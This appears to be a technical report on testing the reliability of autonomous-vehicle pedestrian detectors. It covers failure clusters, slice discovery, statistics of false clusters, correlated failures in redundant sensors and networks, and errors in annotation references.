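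Incomplete records cause a different problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In its example, adjudicators find two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones among 50,000 decisions. A less detailed log might contain only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad show that analysts who try to use such a log cautiously can still make dangerously optimistic claims. Their model assumes the adjudicators' verdicts are correct, and more tests would not reveal an error that the adjudicators make every time.

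## How failures are spread over the input space

Two components can have the same failure rate even if one fails occasionally in all conditions and the other fails often in one condition and almost never elsewhere. A failure cluster is a group of similar inputs on which a component fails far more often than on other inputs. The inputs may be similar in a way people can describe, such as pedestrians at night in rain, or close together by some numerical measure. If failures are evenly spread, the component has about the same failure rate on every sizeable group of similar inputs.

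Burton trusts a pass rate only if failures are equally likely at every input and the tests cover enough of the input space.

### Two detectors with the same miss rate

Detectors A and B both miss 0.1% of pedestrians in operation. A's misses are evenly spread. B misses half of the pedestrians in one condition, which makes up 0.2% of operation, and none elsewhere. If developers draw 500 independent tests at random from operation, the probability of no miss is 0.999^500, or 0.61, for both detectors. B's 0.61 combines the about 37% of test sets in which the condition is absent with the 24% in which it occurs but B detects every pedestrian.

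Each other result, such as one miss or two misses, is also as likely for A as for B, so clustering alone does not bias the estimate. After 500 tests without a miss, the 95% upper limit of 0.6% is equally valid for both. The tests do not need to cover a large portion of the input space, because precision depends on the number of independent tests. Burton's condition is therefore stricter than necessary for tests drawn at random from operation, but it matters when developers choose the tests in some other way. If failures were equally likely everywhere, even a test set recorded entirely at noon would give the right failure rate.

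| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on random tests from operation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected score if the test set omits the condition | 0.1% | 0% |
| Miss rate in operation if the condition grows to 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Probability of five misses in a row | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 16,000 |

If the test set omits the condition, B gets a perfect score however many tests the developers run. If the condition becomes more common, for example because the fleet moves to another city, B's miss rate rises 25-fold while A's stays the same.

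The last row applies to hazards that require a run of misses. It assumes that the condition lasts for all five inputs and that the misses are otherwise independent. B's probability is then 0.002 × 0.5^5. Correlation between frames would make long runs more likely for both detectors.

Burton mentions that a safety requirement can limit how errors are distributed as well as how many there are, for instance by demanding equal error rates across classes of input. Detector A could meet such a requirement, but B could not. However, B is easier to repair, because excluding a single condition from the ODD would help it but not A. Developers who know about the condition can eliminate every miss this way, and doing so reduces operation by only 0.2%.

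### Blocks, strips and points

Software testers studied clustered failures long before carmakers used neural networks. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes faulty software by its failure rate and failure pattern. The failure rate, as defined there, is the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure, regardless of how often each input occurs in use. The failure pattern is the location and shape of the failing inputs within the input space.

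Chan and colleagues distinguished block, strip and point patterns. An emergency braking program with two inputs, speed and distance, could have any of them:

- A wrong entry in a table might affect all speeds from 50 to 60 km/h at distances from 20 to 30 metres. On a chart of speed against distance, the failing inputs form a block.
- The program might brake when a collision is less than 1.9 seconds away, although the specification requires 2.0. It then fails in a narrow strip where distance divided by speed is between 1.9 and 2.0 seconds.
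- A rounding error might affect only certain isolated pairs of values, which appear as scattered points.

*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) fits other shapes into the same scheme, treating a roughly circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip. According to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), Chan and colleagues thought blocks and strips were likely to be more common than points. Huang and colleagues cite several independent studies that found failing inputs in contiguous regions. But a single wrong line in a conventional program can affect a range of inputs, and a neural network has no such lines, so claims about its failure patterns need separate evidence.

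Adaptive random testing, which dates from 2001, takes advantage of contiguous failures. If failing inputs lie next to each other, so do passing ones, and an input far from all passed tests is more likely to fail than one beside them. In the original version, the tester generates several candidates at random, measures the distance from each to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. Suppose the only input is a speed and the tests at 20 and 80 km/h have passed. A candidate at 30 is 10 km/h from the nearest test and one at 50 is 30 km/h away, so the tester runs the one at 50.

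The number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. With 10 candidates per step, 10,000 tests require about 500 million calculations. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (2024) discusses Arcuri and Briand's critique on this point and reports that the extra computation often outweighs the benefit. It proposes keeping a running count of short sequences in earlier tests instead of comparing tests in pairs. On six web applications, this method covered, on average, four times as many distinct targets as random testing.

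It is also hard to choose a suitable distance measure for camera images. Two photographs of the same empty street, one in sun and one under cloud, can differ in almost every pixel, while adding a child far from the camera changes only a few. Testers who space their tests by pixel distance might therefore collect images that vary widely in lighting but little in the pedestrians they show. With a better measure, evenly spaced tests might expose B's weakness sooner than random ones, but like other tests designed to expose faults, they would not give a failure rate.

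### Adding up cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine local failure rates into an overall one. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate:

λ = sum over all cells of (probability that an input in operation falls into the cell × probability of failure within the cell)

This is the reweighting formula from the lighting example, with cells in place of lighting conditions. If one cell contained exactly detector B's condition, it would contribute 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.1%, and the other cells would contribute nothing.

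Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on an artificial task in which a network sorts points in a square into two categories. The sides of the square have length 1. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same correct answer. The recorded data suggested a limit of 0.004013, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
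2. Estimate how often operating inputs fall into each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which spreads the weight of each recorded point smoothly over its surroundings.
3. Find the correct answer for each cell from the labels of the recorded points in it. If a cell has no recorded points, take the network's own most frequent answer as correct. If it has points with conflicting labels, assume that the network always fails there.
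4. Run the network on random points from each cell and count the wrong answers.
5. Multiply the two probabilities for each cell, add the products, and use the variances of the estimates to calculate an upper limit.

The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when all cells had equal weight. The weighted rate is higher because the network tended to fail near the border between the two categories, where operating inputs were also common. The published upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. But the stated formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which would give a limit of about 0.88% with the published variance of 0.000004. The published limit fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, not the variance.

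The network's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, well above either limit. The third step may explain part of the difference. If the network is wrong on 90% of the points in a cell without recorded data, its most frequent answer is the wrong one, and the method counts a failure rate of 10%. Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. A severe failure cluster in a region without data violates this assumption, so the method can greatly underestimate the contribution of the kind of cluster that a test set has missed.

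The calculation cannot be done in this form for images because there would be too many cells. In a second demonstration, Dong and colleagues use 256-by-256-pixel colour images from a simulated underwater vehicle. Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, so even if each number had only two possible ranges, there would be about 10^59,185 cells.

They therefore compress each image to eight numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. They estimate the operating probabilities from the compressed versions, turn these versions back into images, and test small variations of a random sample of those images. This makes the calculation feasible, but the cells now surround only recorded images, so no cell contains fog if nobody recorded it. The reconstruction also keeps the main objects but blurs the background, so it may remove the detail that triggers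 a failure.

For the operating probabilities, Dong and colleagues also assume that the recorded data follow the operating distribution, which they concede may be false because developers often balance their training data across categories. They treat successive inputs as independent as well.

### How slice discovery works

Developers can use slice discovery methods to search their test results for weak slices instead of dividing the whole input space. A weak slice is a group of test inputs that have a high failure rate and share a describable property. The shared property matters because collecting all the failures would produce a group with a 100% failure rate but tell developers nothing new.

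Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for groups of similar images. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. An algorithm then links each image to its nearest neighbours and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights that maximise:

sum over images of (w_i × l_i) + c × sum over pairs of images of (w_i × w_j × q_ij)

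Here l_i measures the component's error on image i, and q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours images with large errors, and the second favours images that are neighbours of each other. The constant c sets the balance between the two sums, and a cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice. The images with the highest weights form the slice, and a person then looks at some of them to work out what they have in common.

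In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from a list of attributes that matter in the ODD, such as occlusion and clothing colour. They use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to tag each pedestrian with these attributes. A search algorithm called SliceLine then ranks slices, which are subsets of the data that share one attribute value or a pair of values, by error rate and size. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single-attribute slices and 144 two-attribute slices, or 162 candidates. *HiBug2* (2025) also searches combinations of attributes and is meant to predict weak slices that have not yet appeared in the data.

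The attribute search gives a description of each slice, but it can find only weaknesses on its list. A search by similarity can find unexpected weaknesses, although people may not be able to tell what the images in a slice share. Gannamaneni and colleagues compared both approaches on a network meant to recognise people in portrait photographs. The worst slice found by DOMINO, a similarity method, contained 64% of the people the network had failed to recognise, and they consider such a slice too general to act on. The dataset's own attribute labels pointed to a more specific problem, frequent failures on people wearing hats.

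Automatic tags can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 4% of all others. If only 70% of those tagged as dark really wear dark clothing, the group's miss rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 4%, or 15.2%. If 90% of the pedestrians without the tag really wear other colours, their miss rate is 5.6%. The tagged groups therefore differ by less than 10 percentage points, although the true difference is 16. Developers who know how accurate the tags are can recover the true rate:

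(15.2% × 0.9 − 5.6% × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 20%

The correction assumes that the detector does not fail more often on people with wrong tags. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true, which is plausible because poor visibility can confuse both networks. In the portrait test, the network failed on 69% of women wearing hats, while the uncorrected estimate was 38% and the corrected one 61%. For people with hats and no beard, however, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% when the true rate was 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is better for safety than underestimating it.

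### Clusters in driving data

Both methods have found weak slices in recordings of traffic. Yu and colleagues trained the YOLOv7 detector on half of 79,863 images from BDD100K and split the rest equally between validation and test data. They searched the validation data for a weak slice and measured performance on the test data.

For pedestrians, the detector's average precision was 71.4% overall and 53.8% in its weak slice. For traffic lights, it was 69.2% overall and 57.3% in the weak slice. The sample images from both slices all showed night scenes. When Yu and colleagues instead picked the images with the largest errors, they saw hardly any common pattern. Night is therefore a weakness of this detector, but it probably does not account for all of its worst errors.

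Gannamaneni and colleagues report error rates for individual pedestrians, using one network trained and tested on BDD100K and another trained and tested on Cityscapes. The last column of the table is each slice's size multiplied by its error rate and divided by the overall rate. The overall rates follow from the published differences.

| Dataset | Overall error rate | Error rate in the worst of the top five slices | Share of pedestrians in that slice | Share of all errors |
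|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 5.7% | 22.1% | 14.2% | about 55% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% | about 65% |

Errors are clearly concentrated in both datasets. The slices are much larger than detector B's and have lower error rates. The largest of the top five slices for BDD100K covers 34% of pedestrians and has an error rate of 12.6%. These results are not evidence that small, severe clusters are rare, because the ranking takes size into account and the search used few attributes.

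The causes of this concentration are less certain. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recur in the slice descriptions for the two datasets. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that BDD100K contains many night scenes and Cityscapes many grey ones, so low contrast may be part of the explanation. When they checked 60 images per attribute, only about 55% of the Cityscapes pedestrians whom CLIP had tagged as dark-skinned actually were. They also removed pedestrians who appear very small in the image, partly because size is so strongly related to errors that it could dominate the search. The error rates in the table therefore apply only to pedestrians who appear larger, who are often closer to the car.

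*VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that helps people examine such slices. For one car detector, it found 13 slices. Experts noticed that the errors in one slice occurred mainly at an airport. The slice with the most missed cars mostly showed streets where cars overlapped in the image. In another slice, only 12% of the detections were correct. A developer can respond to the errors with overlapping cars by collecting more such scenes. The airport slice is harder to interpret, since the cause could be the type of vehicle, the open space or something about one recording.

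### Hidden legs in CityPersons

Burton and colleagues examined a possible weakness inside a network instead of searching its errors. They trained SqueezeNet, a compact neural network, on the pedestrian dataset CityPersons and studied its feature maps, which are grids of values that each show where a visual pattern occurs in an image. They counted a map as active for a pedestrian's lower body if its average value in that region was higher than its average overall.

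Burton and colleagues used 383 test images from Munich and masked the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected. The ten feature maps listed in the paper were active for 80% to 85% of lower bodies before masking and for 5% to 25% afterwards. They conclude that the network has learned to respond to particular body parts.

However, they had chosen these maps for their response to lower bodies, so a sharp fall in activity after masking is not surprising. They did not report how many masked pedestrians the network missed, and it might still detect them through other maps that respond to heads and shoulders. The experiment therefore suggests that failures may cluster among people whose legs are hidden by a parked car or a pram, but does not show that they do.

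A direct test would compare the miss rates for pedestrians whose lower halves are masked and those whose upper halves are. If the network missed many more people in the first group, developers would have good evidence of a cluster, at least for artificial masks. They would then need recordings of people behind real objects. Burton and colleagues conclude more modestly that developers should reconsider whether their test data can reveal faults related to hidden body parts. Even if half of the occluded people in a test set have hidden legs, developers could miss the weakness by looking only at the average miss rate for all occluded people.

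### When a cluster is only chance

Searching many slices produces false clusters even if failures are evenly spread. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians everywhere and a developer examines 162 non-overlapping slices of 100 pedestrians each. A slice contains one miss on average but has a 1.8% chance of containing at least four. The developer should expect about three slices with a miss rate of 4% or more, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Real slices overlap, which changes these figures but doesn't remove the problem.

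The number of candidates grows quickly as developers add attributes. With 40 attributes instead of nine, there are 3,200 single slices and pairs. If a developer tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 160 would look weak by chance.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a slice. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the 162 slices below 5%, the developer can divide 5% by 162 and flag a slice only if its result would occur by chance with a probability of at most 0.03%. In the example, this means at least seven misses. But a slice with a true miss rate of 8% would then have about a 30% chance of going unnoticed.

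The developer can instead use the first search only to pick suspicious slices, then test those slices on fresh data. If the developer collects 100 new pedestrians for each slice and looks for at least four misses, a false cluster has only a 1.8% chance of reaching that threshold again, while a slice with a true miss rate of 8% has a 96% chance. Fresh data also correct the estimated miss rates. The false clusters in the example appeared to have miss rates of at least 4%, but they would average 1% in new data.

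The new pedestrians have to come from different drives. If all the airport errors in *VISLIX* came from one recording, a developer would need to visit other airports to find out whether airports cause the errors.

A slice from the same paper shows how easily an unconfirmed cluster can arise. An expert who suspected that snow affected the car detector searched for images matching "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider until the slice included five false alarms and eight missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply that the slice contained only 11 cars, three of which the detector found. If the sample had been fixed in advance, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 39% to 94%. But the expert chose the boundary while looking at the errors, so even that interval does not apply. Snow may well be a weakness, but confirming it would require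 new snowy images.

Researchers evaluate slice discovery methods on networks whose weak slices are already known. In one such benchmark, which uses images of faces and everyday objects, Yu and colleagues checked the ten images that each method ranked as most typical of the weak slice. With their own method, 47% to 61% of these images belonged to the slice, depending on the type of weakness. With DOMINO, the best of the older methods on most measures, 36% to 53% did. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that such benchmarks mainly cover whole-image classification and omit failures that depend on objects' relative positions, such as a pedestrian partly behind a van. The methods' accuracy on driving data is therefore less well known.

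### Clusters too rare to find

A search can also find nothing because the test set contains too few examples of the relevant condition. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) made three selections of 200 images each from a pool of 1,000 traffic images, one of them at random. Only two images in the pool were tagged as night scenes (0.2%, the same share as detector B's condition), and the random selection included neither. A random draw of 200 would miss both about 64% of the time.

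Hüger's own method ranks images by a risk score that adds points for conditions such as darkness, occlusion and small pedestrians. It selected both night images and, according to Hüger, raised the discovery rate of critical failures from 34.0% to 98.5%. An image counts as a critical failure only if it belongs to one of the listed risk slices and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belong to any of these slices, but all 200 with the highest risk scores do. A random selection could therefore be expected to reach a discovery rate of at most about 37%, even if the detector missed a pedestrian in every image.

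The miss rate per pedestrian was lower in the risk-based selection (87.3%) than in the random one (95.5%). This may be because Hüger tagged images for occlusion, crowds and small pedestrians using the detector's own output, so an image in which it found nobody could not receive these tags. He notes that such tags may share failures with the detector and recommends reporting which conditions have too few examples. This matters for night scenes, because two images are too few to measure a miss rate. Assuming one pedestrian per image, detector B would have a 25% chance of finding the pedestrians in both.

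A larger test set solves this problem only if someone has recorded the relevant condition. Among 10,000 pedestrians sampled independently from operation, about 20 would be in detector B's condition, and B would miss about 10 of them. These misses would stand out even in a search of many slices, because a detector with evenly spread misses would be very unlikely to miss even two of the 20. Without a tag for the condition, the same 10 misses would be scattered over broader slices such as "day" or "urban", where the miss rate would be close to the 0.1% average. A search by image similarity might still group them if the condition affects the embedding enough.

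## Failures shared by redundant sensors and networks

Developers can add a second perception channel to protect a vehicle in conditions where one detector performs poorly. Each channel has its own sensor and network, and detects objects without using the other channel's results. If the vehicle reacts as soon as either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses only the pedestrians that both channels miss. Suppose tests show that each channel misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0001%, or one pedestrian in a million.

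This argument would greatly reduce the testing needed. Showing a miss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,700 tests per channel without a miss, including an allowance for making two claims at once. Showing a rate of one in a million directly takes about 3 million. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, two independent channels would reduce the required 1.5 trillion labelled images to about 52 million, and three to about 1.5 million.

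Multiplying the channels' miss rates implicitly assumes that the channels do not tend to fail on the same inputs. It is also valid only if the vehicle reacts when either channel alone detects a pedestrian. A vehicle that brakes only when both channels agree misses a pedestrian whenever either channel does, so its miss rate is higher than that of a single channel. However, a vehicle that reacts to either channel also acts on the false alarms of both. A single network that merges the data from all sensors is not redundant in this sense, and Gottschalk and colleagues point out that developers can only test it directly.

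### The joint failure rate

Let x be a type of situation, such as a pedestrian at night in rain, and p(x) its share of operation. Channel A fails in a share a(x) of these situations and channel B in a share b(x). Assume that the two channels fail independently of each other within each type of situation. Then

joint failure rate = sum over all x of p(x) × a(x) × b(x)

Write ā and b̄ for the channels' overall failure rates. The covariance of a and b measures whether the situations that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other:

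covariance = sum over all x of p(x) × (a(x) − ā) × (b(x) − b̄)

Multiplying out the brackets leaves the joint failure rate minus ā × b̄, so

joint failure rate = ā × b̄ + covariance

Multiplying the two rates is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose two channels each miss half of the pedestrians in the same 0.2% of operation and none elsewhere, like detector B in the earlier example. Each has a miss rate of 0.1%. Together they miss 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05%, of all pedestrians. This joint rate is 500 times the 0.0001% given by multiplying the two miss rates, so almost all of it comes from the covariance between the channels' misses.

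If the two channels had separate weak conditions, they would never fail together, and the covariance would be slightly negative. But if only a hundredth of each channel's weak condition coincided with the other's, the joint failure rate would be 0.0005%, still five times the product of their individual rates.

The joint miss rate can also be higher than 0.05%. Within the shared condition, both channels may miss the same half of the pedestrians, for example those standing behind a parked van. The joint rate is then 0.1%, and the second channel prevents no misses.

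### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Identical copies would contain the same design faults, but many engineers assumed that separately written versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on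 a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had undergone several million tests.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused more than one to fail. A version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

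Redundancy still helped. In the published counts, a single version failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, and a pair of versions failed together on about 13, an improvement by a factor of more than 50. If failures had been independent, multiplying the versions' failure rates would give an average of less than 0.4 joint failures per pair, an improvement by a factor of almost 2,000.

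Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes there. They caution that their result may not extend to programs unlike theirs, which had at most 1,004 lines. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later repeated part of the work with a different program and again found that failures were not independent. He argued, however, that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one.

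Eckhardt and Lee had published a general explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams that work without any contact produce versions that fail independently on a given x, but both versions face the same θ(x). The formula for the joint rate then becomes

average joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

On average, the probability that separately written versions fail together is at least the product of their individual failure probabilities, because the variance in difficulty across inputs cannot be negative. It is higher whenever some inputs are harder than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this model as essentially conceptual, because engineers can hardly estimate the variance for a real system.

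*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the covariance between these functions replaces the variance. Because a covariance can be zero or negative, versions built with sufficiently different methods could fail together only as often as independent versions would, or less often. Developers who rely on different sensors hope for the same result.

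### Networks trained separately

Different neural networks can fail on the same difficult inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this in 2021 with small image classifiers, using EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. For each pair of networks, they calculated the correlation between failures, the same measure as r for pairs of frames.

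When the two networks were trained on the same data, the correlation between their failures was about 0.71 for the letters and 0.74 for the photographs. Changing the architecture or the random starting values made hardly any difference, but training the networks on separate halves of the data reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. In the letter task, networks that differed in all three respects each failed on about 10.4% of images. With a correlation of 0.58, both would fail on about 6.5% of images, compared with 1.1% if their failures were independent.

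The networks also shared errors on images they classified confidently. On the half of the letter images where the pair was most confident, the correlation was at least 0.98 even for the most different networks. This value is based on few failures, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on disagreement between networks to reveal confident errors. Some of these errors may come from wrong or ambiguous labels, which count against both networks.

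Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to train two networks to fail independently. When one network gave a wrong answer, an added penalty discouraged the other from assigning probability to the same answer. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy on the letters fell from over 91% to about 72%. Two networks with 72% accuracy would fail together on 7.8% of images even with a correlation of zero, compared with about 6.6% for the ordinary pair, whose correlation was 0.71. A milder penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

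Different views of the same object reduced the correlation further. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their failures was about 0.24. All five were wrong on roughly 3% of digits. Multiplying their individual failure rates, which assumes that the failures are independent, gives about 0.09%.

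The table shows how often two channels that each fail on 0.1% of inputs would fail together at such correlations. The joint failure rate is exactly p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is the failure rate of each channel and r is the correlation between their failures.

| Correlation between failures | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the rate for independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |
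| 0.01 | 0.0011% | 11 |
| 0.24 | 0.024% | 241 |
| 0.58 | 0.058% | 580 |

These are illustrations, because the networks in the study failed on about 10% of images or more, and the correlation can change when failures become rarer. The tasks were also far simpler than driving, and viewing a digit from two angles differs from observing a street with a camera and a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues leave open whether real sensors would do better. Their results show that training networks separately is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

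A developer who wants to multiply the two channels' failure rates must show that the correlation between their failures is close to zero, which takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. For a joint rate of one in a million, the correlation must be no larger than about 0.001. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, confirming this requires about 2.7 million inputs tested on both channels. Independent channels would fail together on only two or three of these inputs, so a smaller test could hardly distinguish one joint failure in a million from several. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for conventional programs, experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at extremely low failure rates.

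Strong dependence is much easier to detect. Among 10,000 pedestrians, the two channels that share a weak condition would fail together on about five, whereas independent channels would have about a 1% chance of failing together even once.

### What different sensors have in common

The strongest argument for redundancy is that cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. A low sun can blind a camera but has little effect on radar. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this approach functional diversity and give the example of aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physics. They consider it untenable to assume that software versions fail independently, but they see clear evidence that diversity improves reliability somewhat.

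Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed how cameras, radar and lidar fail in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They find it reasonable to assume that the sensors fail independently under isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar continues to measure distances. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar because it reduces contrast in the image and weakens the laser returns. Radar copes well with fog, but dirt or water on its cover weakens its signal, and dirt or ice can also block a lidar's window.

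Possenti and colleagues also describe shared causes of failure unrelated to weather. A delay or a frozen frame in one sensor's software can make the vehicle combine data from different moments. If a sensor shifts on its mounting, its measurements no longer line up with the others', although each sensor still appears to work normally. Faults can combine, as when a misaligned sensor operates in fog. The review is qualitative and gives no joint failure rates.

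Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can add 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Engineers can use it to see how a perception component reacts to these faults. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity of the faults against damaged sensors, and they advise against reading the results as safety figures. The toolkit processes each sensor's data separately, so engineers studying a shared cause of failure have to coordinate the faults across sensors themselves.

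The same object can be hard for several types of sensor to detect. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes fail to separate from the background. It concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can often reduce the influence of common causes of failure but not eliminate it, and that risk assessments have to model the dependence between failures.

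Using sensors that work on different physical principles also does not protect against gaps in the training data. If a developer's recordings contain no one lying on the road, the camera network and the lidar network may both fail to recognise such a person, even though both sensors register the body clearly. In the 2021 experiments, separate training data reduced the correlation more than any other difference between networks given the same images. Sensors on one test vehicle record the same streets and people, so their networks normally lack separate training data.

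### Recordings that include the shared conditions

To measure how often two channels fail together, developers need synchronised recordings of both sensors observing the same object. They also have to score each channel's output before the vehicle's software combines the two. Separate test sets for camera and radar can establish ā and b̄ but not the covariance.

Developers also have to count failures per object. If two detectors each miss a different pedestrian in the same image, both have failed on that image, although together they found everyone. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes object-level reliability measures for combined detectors.

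Synchronised recordings are still not enough if they omit conditions that are hard for both sensors. In this invented example, a camera and a radar fail independently within each condition.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Camera miss rate | Radar miss rate | Contribution to the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Low sun | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
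| Slush covering both sensors | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.025% |

The camera misses about 0.25% of pedestrians overall and the radar misses 0.15%. If these failures were independent, both sensors would miss 0.00037% of pedestrians. Together they miss about 0.025%, or 68 times as many, and 99% of these shared misses come from slush.

If the developers recorded only in dry weather, the two sensors would appear independent. The radar misses 0.1% of pedestrians in both ordinary conditions and low sun, so the covariance between the two sensors' misses would be zero in the dry recordings. Tests in low sun would confirm that the radar compensates for the camera's weakness, but they would not show how the sensors perform in slush.

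Measuring the joint miss rate in a severe shared condition takes comparatively few recordings. With 200 independent pedestrians in slush, the developers should see about 50 joint misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 32% for the joint miss rate in that condition. If they know the condition's share of operation, they can multiply the rate by that share, as in the reweighting formula. To find such conditions, they would look for causes that affect both channels, including dirt, heavy snow, stationary objects and people in unusual postures. Only a large random sample of synchronised driving can put a limit on the contribution of causes that nobody thought of.

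The developers also need to know which objects were there. If annotators work only from the two sensors' recordings, they may never label a pedestrian who is invisible in both, and the score will not include the joint miss. The developers could count such misses by recording with an additional sensor that stays clean, or by staging scenes with people in known positions.

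## Errors in the labels and reference measurements

Annotators sometimes overlook people visible in the recordings, draw boxes in the wrong place or disagree about what counts as a pedestrian. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes the ground truth, which describes the world perfectly, from a reference, which approximates it. Every real test uses a reference, and errors in the reference can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

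### Sources of reference answers

In most public driving datasets, human annotators mark the objects in the test vehicle's camera images or lidar points, often starting from boxes that software has proposed. The software runs after the drive, so it can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. This method needs no extra equipment, but the annotators see the street from the same position as the sensors under test. *Drones as Annotators* (Zhu, Wang and Feng, 2026) points out that a completely blocked object leaves no evidence for a label.

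Developers can save labour by letting a large pretrained model produce the labels, but they must set a confidence threshold above which they accept its boxes. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), one such model detected 89% of the human-labelled objects in a set of everyday photographs at a low threshold, but only about 60% of its boxes were correct. At a high threshold, 94% of its boxes were correct, but it detected only 56% of the objects. Automatic labels compared worst with human ones on driving images, probably because the models had been trained on few pictures taken from a car.

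Crowded scenes are also difficult to label automatically. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compares three automatic methods with human labels of people inside buildings. The methods' average precision was between 0.90 and 0.96 in most scenes, but between 0.43 and 0.78 in the scene where people were most occluded and appeared smallest. People can correct automatic labels, but *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this is slow because the errors are unpredictable.

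Separate sensors can provide a reference that doesn't depend on the test vehicle's view. According to Hoss and colleagues, a satellite receiver that uses correction data locates a road user to within a few centimetres, but buildings, trees and tunnels disturb the signal. Only road users who carry a receiver appear in the data, and carrying one in a backpack changes how a pedestrian appears to the sensors under test. A drone can record the area behind parked cars but not under treetops or bridges, and engineers have to align its data with the vehicle's in time and space.

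Hoss and colleagues also describe using a vote among the vehicle's own sensors as the reference. If most sensors detect a pedestrian and one does not, engineers count a miss for that sensor. This could work for large fleets without human labour, but if slush covered most of the sensors, the pedestrian would also be missing from the reference.

### Faults in the boxes

Reference data can omit an object, give it the wrong class or misplace its bounding box. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) also mention missing attributes, such as occlusion. Without occlusion labels, developers cannot calculate a separate miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians.

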